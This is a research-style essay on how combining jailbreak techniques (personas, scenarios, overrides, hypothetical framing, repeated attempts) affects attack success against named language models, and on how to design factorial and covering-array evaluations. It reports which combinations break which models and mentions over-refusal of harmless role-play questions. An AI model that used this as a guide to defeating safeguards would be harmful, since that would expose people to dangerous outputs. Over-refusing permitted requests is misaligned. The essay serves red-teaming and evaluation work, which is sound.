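The same prompt worked almost every time on some models and never on others. Newer models generally resisted it better, but the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro barely resisted it at all. The researcher had reported the jailbreak to several developers before publishing, so some later models may resist this particular prompt because their developers fixed the weakness it exploited.

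A model's resistance to one combination of familiar techniques is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to others. The template obtained only one harmful answer from Grok 4.5 in 358 attempts, and that answer was incomplete. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in the same summer, though anyone who ran only the template test would have rated it among the safest models.

An average over all requests can also hide a high rate in one category. Without high reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of the requests in the template, but the rate was 90 per cent for requests about cyberattacks (26 of 29) and 23 per cent for the other 150. By FAR.AI's definition, a result like this would count as a universal jailbreak despite the 34 per cent average.

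The template made at least one model less likely to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests, usually explaining that the information was already public, but none of the same requests inside the template. Most likely, the model or a filter recognised the template as an attack. The evidence of recognition is more direct for Kimi K3, which explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86 per cent of its written reasoning. With high reasoning, it refused every time.

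More reasoning usually made models harder to jailbreak. Of the 19 models that the researcher tested with both less and more reasoning, the attack success rate fell with more reasoning on 11, rose on 4 and stayed the same on 4. Gemini 2.5 was an exception, and summaries of its reasoning suggested that it accepted the template at once and then used the extra reasoning to work out harmful details. Reasoning seems to protect a model only if the model uses some of it to question the request. Timm and colleagues ran most of their tests at high reasoning levels because they assumed this makes a model harder to jailbreak. That is right for most of these models, but it may have made a few easier to jailbreak.

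The template also affected filters differently. The systems around the Grok models blocked between 30 and 41 per cent of the plain requests without returning any text, but let all of them through when they were placed in the template. With the template, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for 64 per cent of the requests without high reasoning, and for all of them with high reasoning. The researcher suspects that Meta checks the model's reasoning for signs of a harmful answer, but outsiders can't confirm this. These figures count only empty responses, so they would miss a filter that returns a polite refusal.

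### Removing a technique and testing it alone

The researcher divided the template into six components and tested the attack with each one removed. Removing one of them reduced the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the attack still worked on almost half of the requests. Five of the six components mattered on at least one model, and their order of importance varied between models. The sixth made no difference on any model, which surprised the researcher. These tests covered only some of the older models, without high reasoning, and removing a component also shortened the prompt.

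Removing one component at a time shows whether it is needed when the other five are present, but not whether it would work alone. The component that mattered so much in attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet might achieve nothing without the rest. The result for the sixth component also doesn't prove that it is useless in general. If two components do the same job, removing only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them this way could wrongly dismiss both.

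Timm and colleagues used another measure, which they call marginal lift. For a technique *T*, it is

lift(*T*) = ASR(combinations with *T*) − ASR(combinations without *T*)

They calculated lift over the random combinations, in which each technique was chosen independently of the others. The techniques that the red-teamer favoured all had positive lift, while several that the red-teamer avoided had no lift or reduced success. But lift is an average over all the techniques that a given technique could be combined with, so one that greatly increases success in one pairing and reduces it in another could have a lift of zero.

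Chowdhury and colleagues tested a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions in all eight combinations, so their role-play experiment can be used to compare all three measures. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, averaged over three open models.

| Part of the prompt | Added to a plain request | Average lift | Removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
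| Persona | +3.7 | +18.5 | −14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +26.7 | −29.3 |
| Closing instructions | +12.5 | +30.5 | −29.7 |

Tested alone, the closing instructions appear more than twice as powerful as the scenario. When each is instead removed from the full prompt, the two appear equally important. Both measures are correct, but a developer who saw only the first column would underestimate all three parts, especially the scenario, and one who saw only the last would not learn that each part has fairly little effect by itself.

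### How the full set of combinations compares with the threshold model

These results also allow a test of the threshold model, in which each technique adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of compliance.

| Parts in the prompt | Predicted compliance | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and scenario | 24% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 32% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 35% | 65.8% |
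| All three | 41% | 80.2% |

All four combinations did much better than the model predicts. The GPT-4 results in *Jailbroken* fell short of the prediction, perhaps because two of the techniques overlapped. A persona, a scenario and a set of instructions overlap less.

Averaging could account for part of the excess. The 13.9 per cent compliance with plain requests combines AdvBench, where compliance was between 0 and 4.5 per cent, with HarmBench, the other set of harmful requests, where it must have been around a quarter. A technique that raises compliance from 0.1 to 1 per cent hardly moves this average, but it multiplies the odds by about ten, and two such techniques together could have a large effect. Concluding that the techniques reinforce each other on the log-odds scale would require a separate prediction for each model and set of requests.

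The newest model Chowdhury and colleagues tested was Qwen3 14B, an open model from 2025. With its reasoning mode off, it refused 99.4 per cent of the plain AdvBench requests but none of those placed in any of the four full role-play prompts. A reply that isn't a refusal isn't always harmful, since it may be vague or irrelevant. The plain requests also came with a standard system message that the role-play versions lacked. Even so, this model's near-perfect refusal rate on plain requests did not predict how it would respond to a full role-play prompt.

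Models still seem to recognise a request as harmful when role play gets them to answer it. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful request and compared the activations they produced. When role play turned a refusal into an answer, the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75 to 80 per cent of its strength at the words of the request, but only 9 to 14 per cent where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26 to 30 per cent of its strength at that point. These figures, from the later layers of three models on AdvBench, fit FAR.AI's finding that models labelled requests as harmful and then answered them under a jailbreak. A safeguard that only improves how well a model recognises harm may therefore do little against such prompts.

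The experiment still only partly tests the three techniques this dispute is about, because its closing instructions are at most partly an override. None of the studies described so far has tested an override, a role-switch and a hypothetical frame in all eight combinations on a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026. Whether such a model can resist each technique alone but fail when all three are combined has not been measured.

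### How much depends on the partner

A persona's effect can vary greatly with the attack used alongside it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* tested seven models with five personas and three automated attack methods. On Llama 2 7B, a conscientious persona raised one method's success rate by 56 points, but it raised another's by only 4 and left the third's unchanged, so tests with only those two methods would have made the persona look harmless.

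These personas were not written as jailbreaks, and a conscientious assistant sounds safe. According to the study, the risk comes from the interaction between the persona, the attack and the model, so a developer can't remove it by banning particular character traits. Llama 2 is old, and the effect may be larger or smaller on current models. But the result agrees with the template study, in which the same component was essential on one model and much less important on another.

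Combining techniques by hand does not necessarily make an attack more successful. In the student conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected in Rome, a harmless-looking context appeared 51 times by itself and 240 times with other techniques. The techniques that worked best alone were changes to the wording, which succeeded 12 times in 41 (29 per cent), and a gradual build-up over several messages, which succeeded 12 times in 36 (33 per cent). DAN, the most effective of the established combinations, had about the same success rate, at 32 per cent.

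Combining techniques may still help, despite these counts. The students could keep trying within a conversation, so those who succeeded early had less reason to try a second technique than those who were refused. Combinations would then appear more often in the hardest conversations, and their success rate would look low even if each added technique improved the odds. One task was also unusually easy, with a success rate of 48 per cent, which could inflate the figures for techniques used more often on that task. To measure what a second technique adds, the researchers would have to assign techniques to requests instead of letting the students choose.

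## Whether the combination itself causes the failures

A higher success rate for a combined prompt suggests that the techniques work better together, but doesn't prove it. Each technique alone might succeed on 2 per cent of requests and the combined prompt on 50 per cent because the combined attack had more attempts, or because a long and elaborate prompt confuses the model whatever it contains. The judge may also have counted harmless answers as harmful, or accepted dangerous-looking answers that were wrong.

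### The number of attempts

A combination can beat the strongest of its techniques and still serve an attacker worse than trying those techniques one after another. Two measures keep these comparisons apart:

gain over best single = ASR(combination) − highest ASR of any one technique

gain over union coverage = ASR(combination) − union coverage of the techniques

Most of the figures in the following example come from *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. The study tested PAIR, the attack in which a second model rewrites the request, on 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model. It used three templates, which tell the rewriting model what kind of persuasion to try, and allowed up to three rounds of rewriting.

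| Attack on Mistral-7B | Requests broken, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Role play | 53 |
| Logical appeal | 55 |
| Appeal to authority | 69 |
| At least one of the three | 88 |
| All three in one prompt (invented) | 80 |

The invented combination's gain is 80 − 69 = 11 points over the best single technique and 80 − 88 = −8 points over union coverage. An attacker who can try only one version of each request should therefore do best with the combination, but one with time for three would do better trying each template in turn. A positive gain over union coverage would prove that the combination succeeded on at least one request where all three templates failed. The negative gain doesn't rule this out, because the combination's 80 successes could include any of the 12 requests on which all three failed.

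Union coverage also mixes the effects of variety and repetition, because trying three templates means making three attempts. After one round of rewriting, the best template had succeeded on 24 requests and the three together on 48. If each run of the best template had an independent 24 per cent chance of success on each request, three runs would succeed on 56 per cent (1 − 0.76³). The true figure would be lower because requests differ in difficulty, but the study ran each template only once, so its results cannot show how much of the rise from 24 to 48 came from variety. A researcher can find out by giving the combination, the best technique and the mixture of techniques the same total number of attempts.

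Tuning an attack is a less visible form of repetition. The same study tested 36 settings of an encoding attack on Mistral-7B. The best succeeded on 81 per cent of requests, while the average across all settings was 16 per cent. Anyone who tunes a combination but runs the single techniques at arbitrary settings could therefore find a gain of tens of percentage points even if combining them added nothing.

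In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters, stopping when the model complied. GPT-4o complied with 89 per cent of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78 per cent. When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with only 0.6 per cent. As a control, they sent each unaltered request 500 times. Over the same number of attempts, the altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model, so the extra attempts alone did not explain the result.

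A single success found through repeated attempts is weak evidence that the prompt itself is effective. When Hughes and colleagues resent their successful text prompts, they got harmful answers only about 30 per cent of the time. A compound prompt found by trying hundreds of variants needs the same retest before anyone attributes its success to its design.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, report combined attacks that succeeded 9 to 68 times as often as their parts added together, but one of those parts was permission to make 100 attempts. On one model, the same prompt's success rate rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 67 per cent with 100.

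Researchers with small budgets may extrapolate instead of running the missing attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so a forecast that worked for the models Hughes and colleagues tested may fail for others.

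The number of answers allowed per request can change which of two attacks looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack based on a fictional scenario succeeded on 32 per cent of requests to Vicuna-7B with one answer per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25. When both attacks had a limit of five answers, the fictional scenario's success rate rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack's fell to 16 per cent. The new limit also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not account for the whole reversal.

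Extra attempts probably do not explain the gains that Chowdhury and colleagues found when they combined parts of role-play prompts. The average success rates of the persona, scenario and closing instructions, each used alone, add up to 63.3 per cent. Their union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one of the three succeeded, cannot exceed that sum. The full prompt succeeded on 80.2 per cent of requests, at least 16.9 points above union coverage. The true gain is probably larger, because 13.9 per cent of plain requests also succeeded and the three parts' successes must have overlapped on many of those.

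### The length and complexity of the prompt

A prompt that combines a persona, a story and an override is longer than a prompt with only one of them. A model might answer because the harmful request is surrounded by so much other text, whatever that text says. This matters to developers because, if length is the cause, the model needs training on long prompts, and training it to resist personas will not help much.

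As a control, the researcher replaces each omitted technique with harmless filler that has the same length, structure and position but gives the model no reason to comply. For example, a description of someone irrelevant to the request could replace the persona, and rules about spelling could replace rules about how to answer. A prompt with one real technique and two pieces of filler is then as long as the full combination.

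Suppose, with invented figures, that the plain request succeeds 2 per cent of the time, the request with three pieces of filler 30 per cent, and the real combination 50 per cent. Length and structure could account for 28 of the 48 points gained, leaving 20 for the content of the techniques. If the filler left the rate at 2 per cent, length and structure would account for none of the gain.

Filler is never neutral. Rules about spelling still add to what the model has to process, which matters if Shida and colleagues are right that a compound attack works by overloading it. An irrelevant passage may also look suspicious and make a refusal more likely. A careful researcher would therefore use several kinds of filler and check that the conclusion doesn't depend on which kind is used.

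Matching the word count alone would not be enough. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared several measures of complexity on real conversations and found that most were not strongly correlated, so two prompts of the same length can differ greatly in other respects. The study also found that real jailbreak conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that complexity is not the main reason everyday jailbreaks work, although many of the attempts in the study may have failed.

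Extreme length affects models. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added padding to the tasks of AI agents to isolate the effect of a long context. In preliminary runs, performance began to fall markedly at about 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments in which a model reads text) and soon approached zero. Most jailbreaks are far shorter. The 28 in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* added a median of about 4,700 tokens to a question, and many of those were encodings that lengthen the text. But a model may also respond differently to 500 tokens than to 50, and tests with book-length padding can't show whether it does.

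The best evidence against length as the explanation comes from studies of single techniques. In *Jailbroken*, two attacks on GPT-4 lost most or all of their effect when the researchers changed what the added instructions said but kept their form. Arditi and colleagues found that a random string did not suppress the refusal signal the way an optimised string of the same length did.

Nobody has run this control on the combinations discussed here. Chowdhury and colleagues came close by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that matched them in topic, grammatical form and requested format. Both requests sit inside the same role-play text, so comparing them isolates the effect of the harmful goal. But the full prompts were longer than the prompts with one or two parts, and the test that removed components from a template also shortened the prompt.

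### Errors in scoring

Judges can disagree almost completely about the same attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* applied eight attacks to three open models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the stock phrases of refusal. A trained classifier rated how risky the answer was. The third judge was Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed the written criteria of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. These give

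score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less widely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

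Most answers to the translated requests neither refused nor helped. Of 50 Vicuna-7B answers that the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching could not recognise this because the answers contained no refusal phrase, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot assist.

The Qwen3 judge was much stricter than the classifier about translated requests but more lenient about fiction, so no fixed correction would make their results agree. The 2.7 per cent figure may not be the true rate either, because the researchers applied StrongREJECT's scoring criteria with a different model and did not check its verdicts against independent human labels.

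Persona and fictional answers are especially hard to score. A model may refuse in character, without any of the usual wording, and keyword matching will count the refusal as a successful attack. A character may also boast about a crime in vivid, menacing language without revealing anything a reader could use. It is just as easy to miss a harmful answer. Working instructions may be scattered through dialogue or come from a villain whom the narrator condemns, and a judge whose examples were mostly direct questions and answers may classify the whole text as harmless fiction. The zero in the table might reflect this mistake, but nobody has labelled the answers to check.

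The tone of an answer can influence a judge even when the content stays the same. In a separate test, the researchers had three models rate the quality of answers to ordinary questions on a ten-point scale. Rewriting the answers in a fearful tone, while trying to preserve their information, lowered the models' average ratings by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. A judge that responds to tone may also treat an answer from a persona differently from the same answer in the assistant's usual voice, although this test measured quality rather than harm.

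These errors matter most when they affect combined attacks more than single ones. Suppose that a single technique and a combination both truly succeed on 30 per cent of requests, and that the judge recognises 80 per cent of real successes in each case. It wrongly passes 2 per cent of failed attempts with the single technique, but 30 per cent with the combination, because the combination produces more theatrical answers. The measured rates are then

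single technique: 0.80 × 30 + 0.02 × 70 = 25.4 per cent

combination: 0.80 × 30 + 0.30 × 70 = 45.0 per cent

The judge has created an apparent gain of almost 20 points. If it missed most real successes in fictional answers, it could hide a real gain. Even a high overall agreement rate between the judge and humans doesn't rule out either problem. Researchers need people to label a sample of answers from each technique and each combination without knowing which attack produced each answer.

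Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless answers as successful attacks has about a 39.5 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 attempts, if its errors are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* shows the effect with plain requests to Llama 2 7B, each sent 100 times. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80 per cent and the Qwen3 judge for 50 per cent. A researcher who read the answers informally put the figure at about 42 per cent. Hughes and colleagues addressed this problem by checking every apparent success by hand, which is practical for 159 requests but not for hundreds of combinations.

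Doubtful labels from the judge also weaken the evidence in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment that extra attempts don't explain the failures. The gains from adding a scenario or closing instructions are large enough to hold up even if those labels are wrong, but the smaller gain over union coverage, at least 16.9 points, might not hold up.

### Whether combined attacks spoil the answers

An attack can get past a model's refusal and still get a wrong answer. The higher success rate then correctly shows that the model stopped refusing, but overstates what the attacker gained. Judges that rate how specific and convincing an answer is do not solve this problem, because a wrong answer can also be specific and convincing.

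*The Jailbreak Tax* gets round the difficulty by using questions with known answers. Nikolić and her co-authors took school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made models refuse them. They did so with a standing instruction, by further training, or by rewriting the mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured accuracy only on the questions that the model answered. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

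tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Without a jailbreak or any instruction to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9 per cent of the school problems. A loss of about nine-tenths of that accuracy, the largest measured, would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. The loss varied widely between attacks, and an instruction that only cancelled the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy. The loss therefore came from the jailbreaks, not from teaching the model to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused the bomb-themed problems because of its own safety training, lost up to 26 per cent of its accuracy. Two of the attacks got past its refusals more than 99 per cent of the time.

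The attacks that reduced performance most used another model to rewrite the prompt, sometimes mixing role play, fiction and emotional pressure. They are the closest thing in the study to compound jailbreaks. But the rewriting itself may have damaged the questions. In one of these attacks, TAP, the researchers told the rewriting model to leave the core of the question alone, and performance still fell sharply. They did not test the kinds of persuasion one at a time, so the effect of combining them remains unknown.

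That study compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger models did not lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, from Anthropic, found the opposite in newer models. The researchers tested Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on five sets of harmless biology questions, using 28 jailbreaks. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to reason first, and kept the most accurate, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7 per cent.

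Part of the improvement came from better decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, and Opus 4.5 could read some that Haiku 4.5 could not. From Sonnet 4 onwards, jailbreaks based on role play or injected instructions usually reduced accuracy by less than 10 per cent. An override, a persona and a story are more like these jailbreaks than like ciphers, so combining the three would probably not reduce a current model's accuracy on simple questions by much.

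The 2026 study does not refute all of the earlier one. It tests only fixed templates that need no second model to write them, so it leaves out the type of attack with the highest tax in 2025. Even a model capable enough to decode a cipher can't recover a detail that a rewriting model has deleted from the question. Anthropic tested only its own models, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past its current classifiers. The questions were harmless, and the researchers assume that losses would be similar on dangerous ones.

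Anthropic's catalogue labels 17 of the 28 jailbreaks with at least two mechanisms, but 14 of those 17 include some form of encoding. A large accuracy loss could therefore come from the cipher rather than the combination, and the study has no results for the separate parts. Jailbreaks that add more text do tend to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69, or 0.72 among the nine that do not rely on ciphers). If each extra technique makes the prompt longer, a combination may reduce accuracy somewhat more than its parts do. The correlation can't show that length causes the loss, because elaborate attacks also differ from simple ones in other ways.

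The loss in performance seems to return when tasks are harder. Across all models, the average loss was 12.0 per cent on biology questions that mostly test recall and 21.8 per cent on those that demand the most reasoning. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals a set of research tasks that required searching and delegating work. Nine jailbreaks reduced its scores by an average of 40 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent on single questions. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the test had only 30 tasks per jailbreak and the agent often failed to keep to the assigned cipher.

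Lost accuracy can change which attack comes out ahead. Suppose that a single technique succeeds on 60 per cent of requests and reduces accuracy by 5 per cent, while a combination succeeds on 80 per cent. Multiplying the success rate by the accuracy retained gives the single technique a score of 57 per cent. With the average accuracy loss of Haiku 4.5, the combination scores 53.5 per cent and is the worse attack. With that of Opus 4.6, it scores 73.8 per cent and is clearly better. Poor answers could therefore cancel a combination's advantage on weaker models, but probably not on the strongest ones, at least for questions that the model can answer in one step.

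### What existing studies rule out

In *Jailbroken*, the combination worked against Claude v1.3 on requests for which every technique had failed alone. Extra attempts cannot explain this, because the model gave only one answer per prompt, with almost no randomness. A large scoring error is also unlikely, because the answers were labelled by hand. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results on newer open models also suggest that combining techniques itself causes failures, but their labels are less certain. FAR.AI's tests can't show whether it does, because they did not include single techniques.

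Length and structure could still explain all of these gains, because no study described here has compared a combination with harmless filler. The studies that compared combinations with their parts also did not test whether the model's answers were of little use, because none of them used questions with known answers. Such answers would make a successful attack less harmful, but they could not explain why the model stopped refusing.

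Even if a gain persisted under every control, it would still be unclear whether the techniques reinforce one another or each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of compliance. So far, the evidence that a combined prompt can succeed where its parts fail is considerably stronger than the evidence that the techniques, rather than the additional text, cause that success.

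## How to design an evaluation that covers combinations

To find out what an override, a role-switch and a hypothetical frame do together, a tester has to try every way of including or omitting them. Three techniques give 2³ = 8 conditions, from the plain request to all three in one prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues used this approach, called a full factorial design, for the parts of their role-play prompts.

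### Setting up the eight conditions

Every harmful request should appear in all eight conditions, so that no condition has easier requests than another. The tester collects the same number of answers to each request in each condition, keeps the model's settings the same, and puts harmless filler of similar length in place of any missing technique.

A study with only one persona measures the effect of that persona, which may not generalize to other role-switches. The tester should therefore write several versions of each technique, assign them to requests at random, and keep each request's versions the same throughout.

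The test also needs harmless requests in the same frames, such as a persona in a story who asks how to bake bread. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing anything that looks like role play, much as Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question about a mythical creature.

The results below are invented. They assume 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, with ten answers to each request in every condition, so each percentage is calculated from 2,000 answers. The ASR here is a share of answers, not of requests.

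| Techniques in the prompt | Harmful answers | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Override | 20 | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Role-switch | 40 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Hypothetical framing | 60 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Override and role-switch | 50 | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Override and hypothetical framing | 80 | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| Role-switch and hypothetical framing | 360 | 18.0% | 3.0% |
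| All three | 400 | 20.0% | 11.0% |

### Estimating separate effects and interactions

Four pairs of rows differ only in whether the prompt contains the override. Adding it raises the ASR by 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 percentage points, an average of 1.0. The same calculation gives 8.5 points for the role-switch and 9.75 for the hypothetical frame.

The averages hide the most important result. The role-switch adds only 1.5 points when there is no hypothetical frame, but 15 or 16 points when there is one. The interaction between the two, in percentage points and without the override, is

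ASR(both) − ASR(role-switch) − ASR(hypothetical) + ASR(plain) = 18 − 2 − 3 + 0.5 = 13.5

With the override in every prompt, the interaction is 20 − 2.5 − 4 + 1 = 14.5 points. The two figures differ by 1.0 point, which is the three-way interaction. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9, so we see no sign that the override changes how the other two attacks work together.

The 13.5-point interaction has an interval of about 11.5 to 15.5, so chance can't explain it. But techniques that each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of compliance can also produce a positive interaction in percentage points. On that assumption, the separate rates predict 11.2 per cent for the role-switch and hypothetical frame together. The measured 18 per cent is higher, by 0.56 on the log-odds scale. The standard error of that difference is the square root of

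Σ (1/harmful answers + 1/other answers)

summed over the four conditions in the calculation. It comes to 0.38, so the interval runs from −0.19 to 1.31 and includes zero. The tester can't yet say that the techniques reinforce each other on this scale.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the plain requests, which produced only ten harmful answers. If the tester collected 10,000 plain answers instead of 2,000 and the rate stayed at 0.5 per cent, the interval would shrink to about 0.05 to 1.06 and just exclude zero. It may therefore be worth making the most attempts with plain requests, even though they look like the least interesting condition.

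These intervals treat every answer as independent, which is too optimistic because ten answers to the same request tend to resemble one another. A better method is to draw whole requests at random with replacement, keep all of each request's answers in all eight conditions, and redo the calculation. The spread of the estimates over a few thousand repetitions gives the interval.

The developer also needs to compare the combination with the single techniques at an equal number of attempts. Suppose that ten attempts per request with all three techniques combined succeeded on 90 of the 200 requests, while ten attempts per request divided among the single techniques succeeded on 28. Extra attempts couldn't explain the combination's advantage of 31 percentage points.

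In this example, the developer should conclude that the low scores on isolated tests were misleading and that the model is weakest against a persona inside a hypothetical frame. That conclusion doesn't depend on the unsettled log-odds question. The override adds little to the attack, but it makes the model refuse 6 to 8 per cent more of the harmless requests. The model seems to react to the override's wording without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

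The harmless requests also matter after retraining. If retraining cut the ASR for all three techniques from 20 to 1 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 11 to 60 per cent, the model would mostly have learned to refuse the frame, whether or not the request inside it was harmful.

### What random samples and expert choices can show

Testing every combination of techniques, known as a full factorial test, soon becomes impractical. Twelve techniques give 132 ordered pairs, as in Bugnot and colleagues' study, and 4,096 combinations if each technique can be included or left out. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million variants, so a tester has to choose which ones to run.

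A random sample can show how common successful combinations are. If a share *s* of all variants works, the chance that *n* random draws all fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *s* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 draws without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.3 per cent. In a set of 100 million variants, that bound still allows for about 300,000 that work. Reducing that number to 30,000 would take 10,000 draws without a success, and reducing it to 100 would take about 3 million.

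Timm and colleagues use this rule to calculate their minimum attack cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound applies only to their sampling method, which drew about equal numbers for each of the 23 techniques that carry the request. It also covers only jailbreaks that their test can detect. If judges' errors made the test miss half of the universal jailbreaks, the bound would double to 0.6 per cent, or 600,000 variants.

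A clean random sample still gives a developer some information about an attacker who searches at random with the same tools. If 0.3 per cent of variants work, that attacker needs about 330 tries on average to find one, and more if the true share is lower. This is a weak guarantee because a program can make 330 tries in an afternoon.

Variants an expert chooses are better evidence about a skilled attacker, but they can't give such a bound because they don't represent the whole set. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, the expert's choices worked far more often than the random ones. But a single red-teamer made all those choices, and another might favour different techniques. A stronger test would use several experts who work separately and record how long each spends.

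### Covering arrays

Software testers face the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often solve it with covering arrays. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. Each test covers many pairs at once, so the list can be short. Testers can also build arrays that cover every combination of values for any three or more settings.

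*Software testers unite*, a Ministry of Testing article for practitioners, includes an array for five on/off settings. Here the settings are five techniques, A to E, where 1 means present, 0 means absent, and a dash means either value works.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
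| 5 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five techniques make ten pairs, and each pair has four settings. B and E are both present in runs 2 and 4, only B is present in run 5, only E is present in run 6, and neither is present in runs 1 and 3. Checking the other nine pairs in the same way confirms that the six runs cover all 40 settings. A full factorial test would need 32 runs.

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) gives an array that covers every setting of every triple among ten on/off factors in 13 tests, out of 1,024 possible. With 34 on/off factors, there are about 17 billion possible tests, but 33 are enough to cover every setting of every triple.

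The method works because most software failures involve only a few settings. In 15 years of medical device recalls, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that a single factor caused 65 per cent of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96 per cent. But NIST's 2010 guide, *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, warns that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of bugs or more.

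A simulated computer network shows how this can happen. Kuhn and colleagues looked among its more than 31 million configurations for ones that make it lock up. A set of 28 tests covering every pair of settings found none, while 28 random tests found between 0.25 and 0.75 on average. A set of 752 tests covering every combination of four settings found 14, while 752 random tests found between 10 and 13. They add that a user is unlikely to hit such a configuration by accident, but an attacker who looks for one is much more likely to find it.

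Four runs, the plain request and the three pairs, cover every setting of every two techniques in this dispute. A tester could therefore truthfully report complete pairwise coverage without having put the override, the role-switch and the hypothetical frame in one prompt. With only three techniques, the other four conditions add little work, and the tester should run them.

Covering arrays assume that if two conditions together cause a failure, they cause it whatever other conditions are present. Jailbreaks break this assumption, which holds for the simplest software faults. A persona and a story may succeed as a pair but fail when an override is added, because the override makes the model more likely to refuse. If the array tests that pair only alongside the override, the tester will wrongly conclude that the model resists the pair. Answers also vary between attempts, so each combination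 in the array needs to be tested many times.

Putting many techniques in each test also causes problems. On/off arrays typically switch on about half the factors, so with 12 techniques, each prompt would combine about six and might be unreadable. Testing the order of techniques has the same problem. According to Kuhn and colleagues, two tests can cover every ordered pair of events, one with the events in any order and the other with that order reversed. With Bugnot and colleagues' 12 techniques, each test would rewrite the request 12 times, but two rewritings were often enough to erase a technique.

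The tester can avoid unreadable prompts by restricting which techniques can be combined. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate covering arrays, including NIST's free ACTS. FAR.AI allows only one request-carrying technique per prompt and at most one of 17 changes of form. An array covering all pairs in its set would therefore need at least 23 × 18 = 414 runs, counting "no change" as an eighteenth option and assuming that every pairing is valid. If all 18 options were equally likely, 1,000 random draws would miss only about 8 per cent of these pairings. The draws would also let the tester put a bound on the share of variants that work.

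*TestifAI* (2026), a study of tests for deep-learning systems, points out that covering arrays ensure variety but don't predict how interactions change a model's behaviour. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing tests. They asked four models 1,500 questions about photographs, altering the image (for example by blurring it), the text (for example by adding typing errors), or both. Each question had 40 versions with one alteration and 400 with two.

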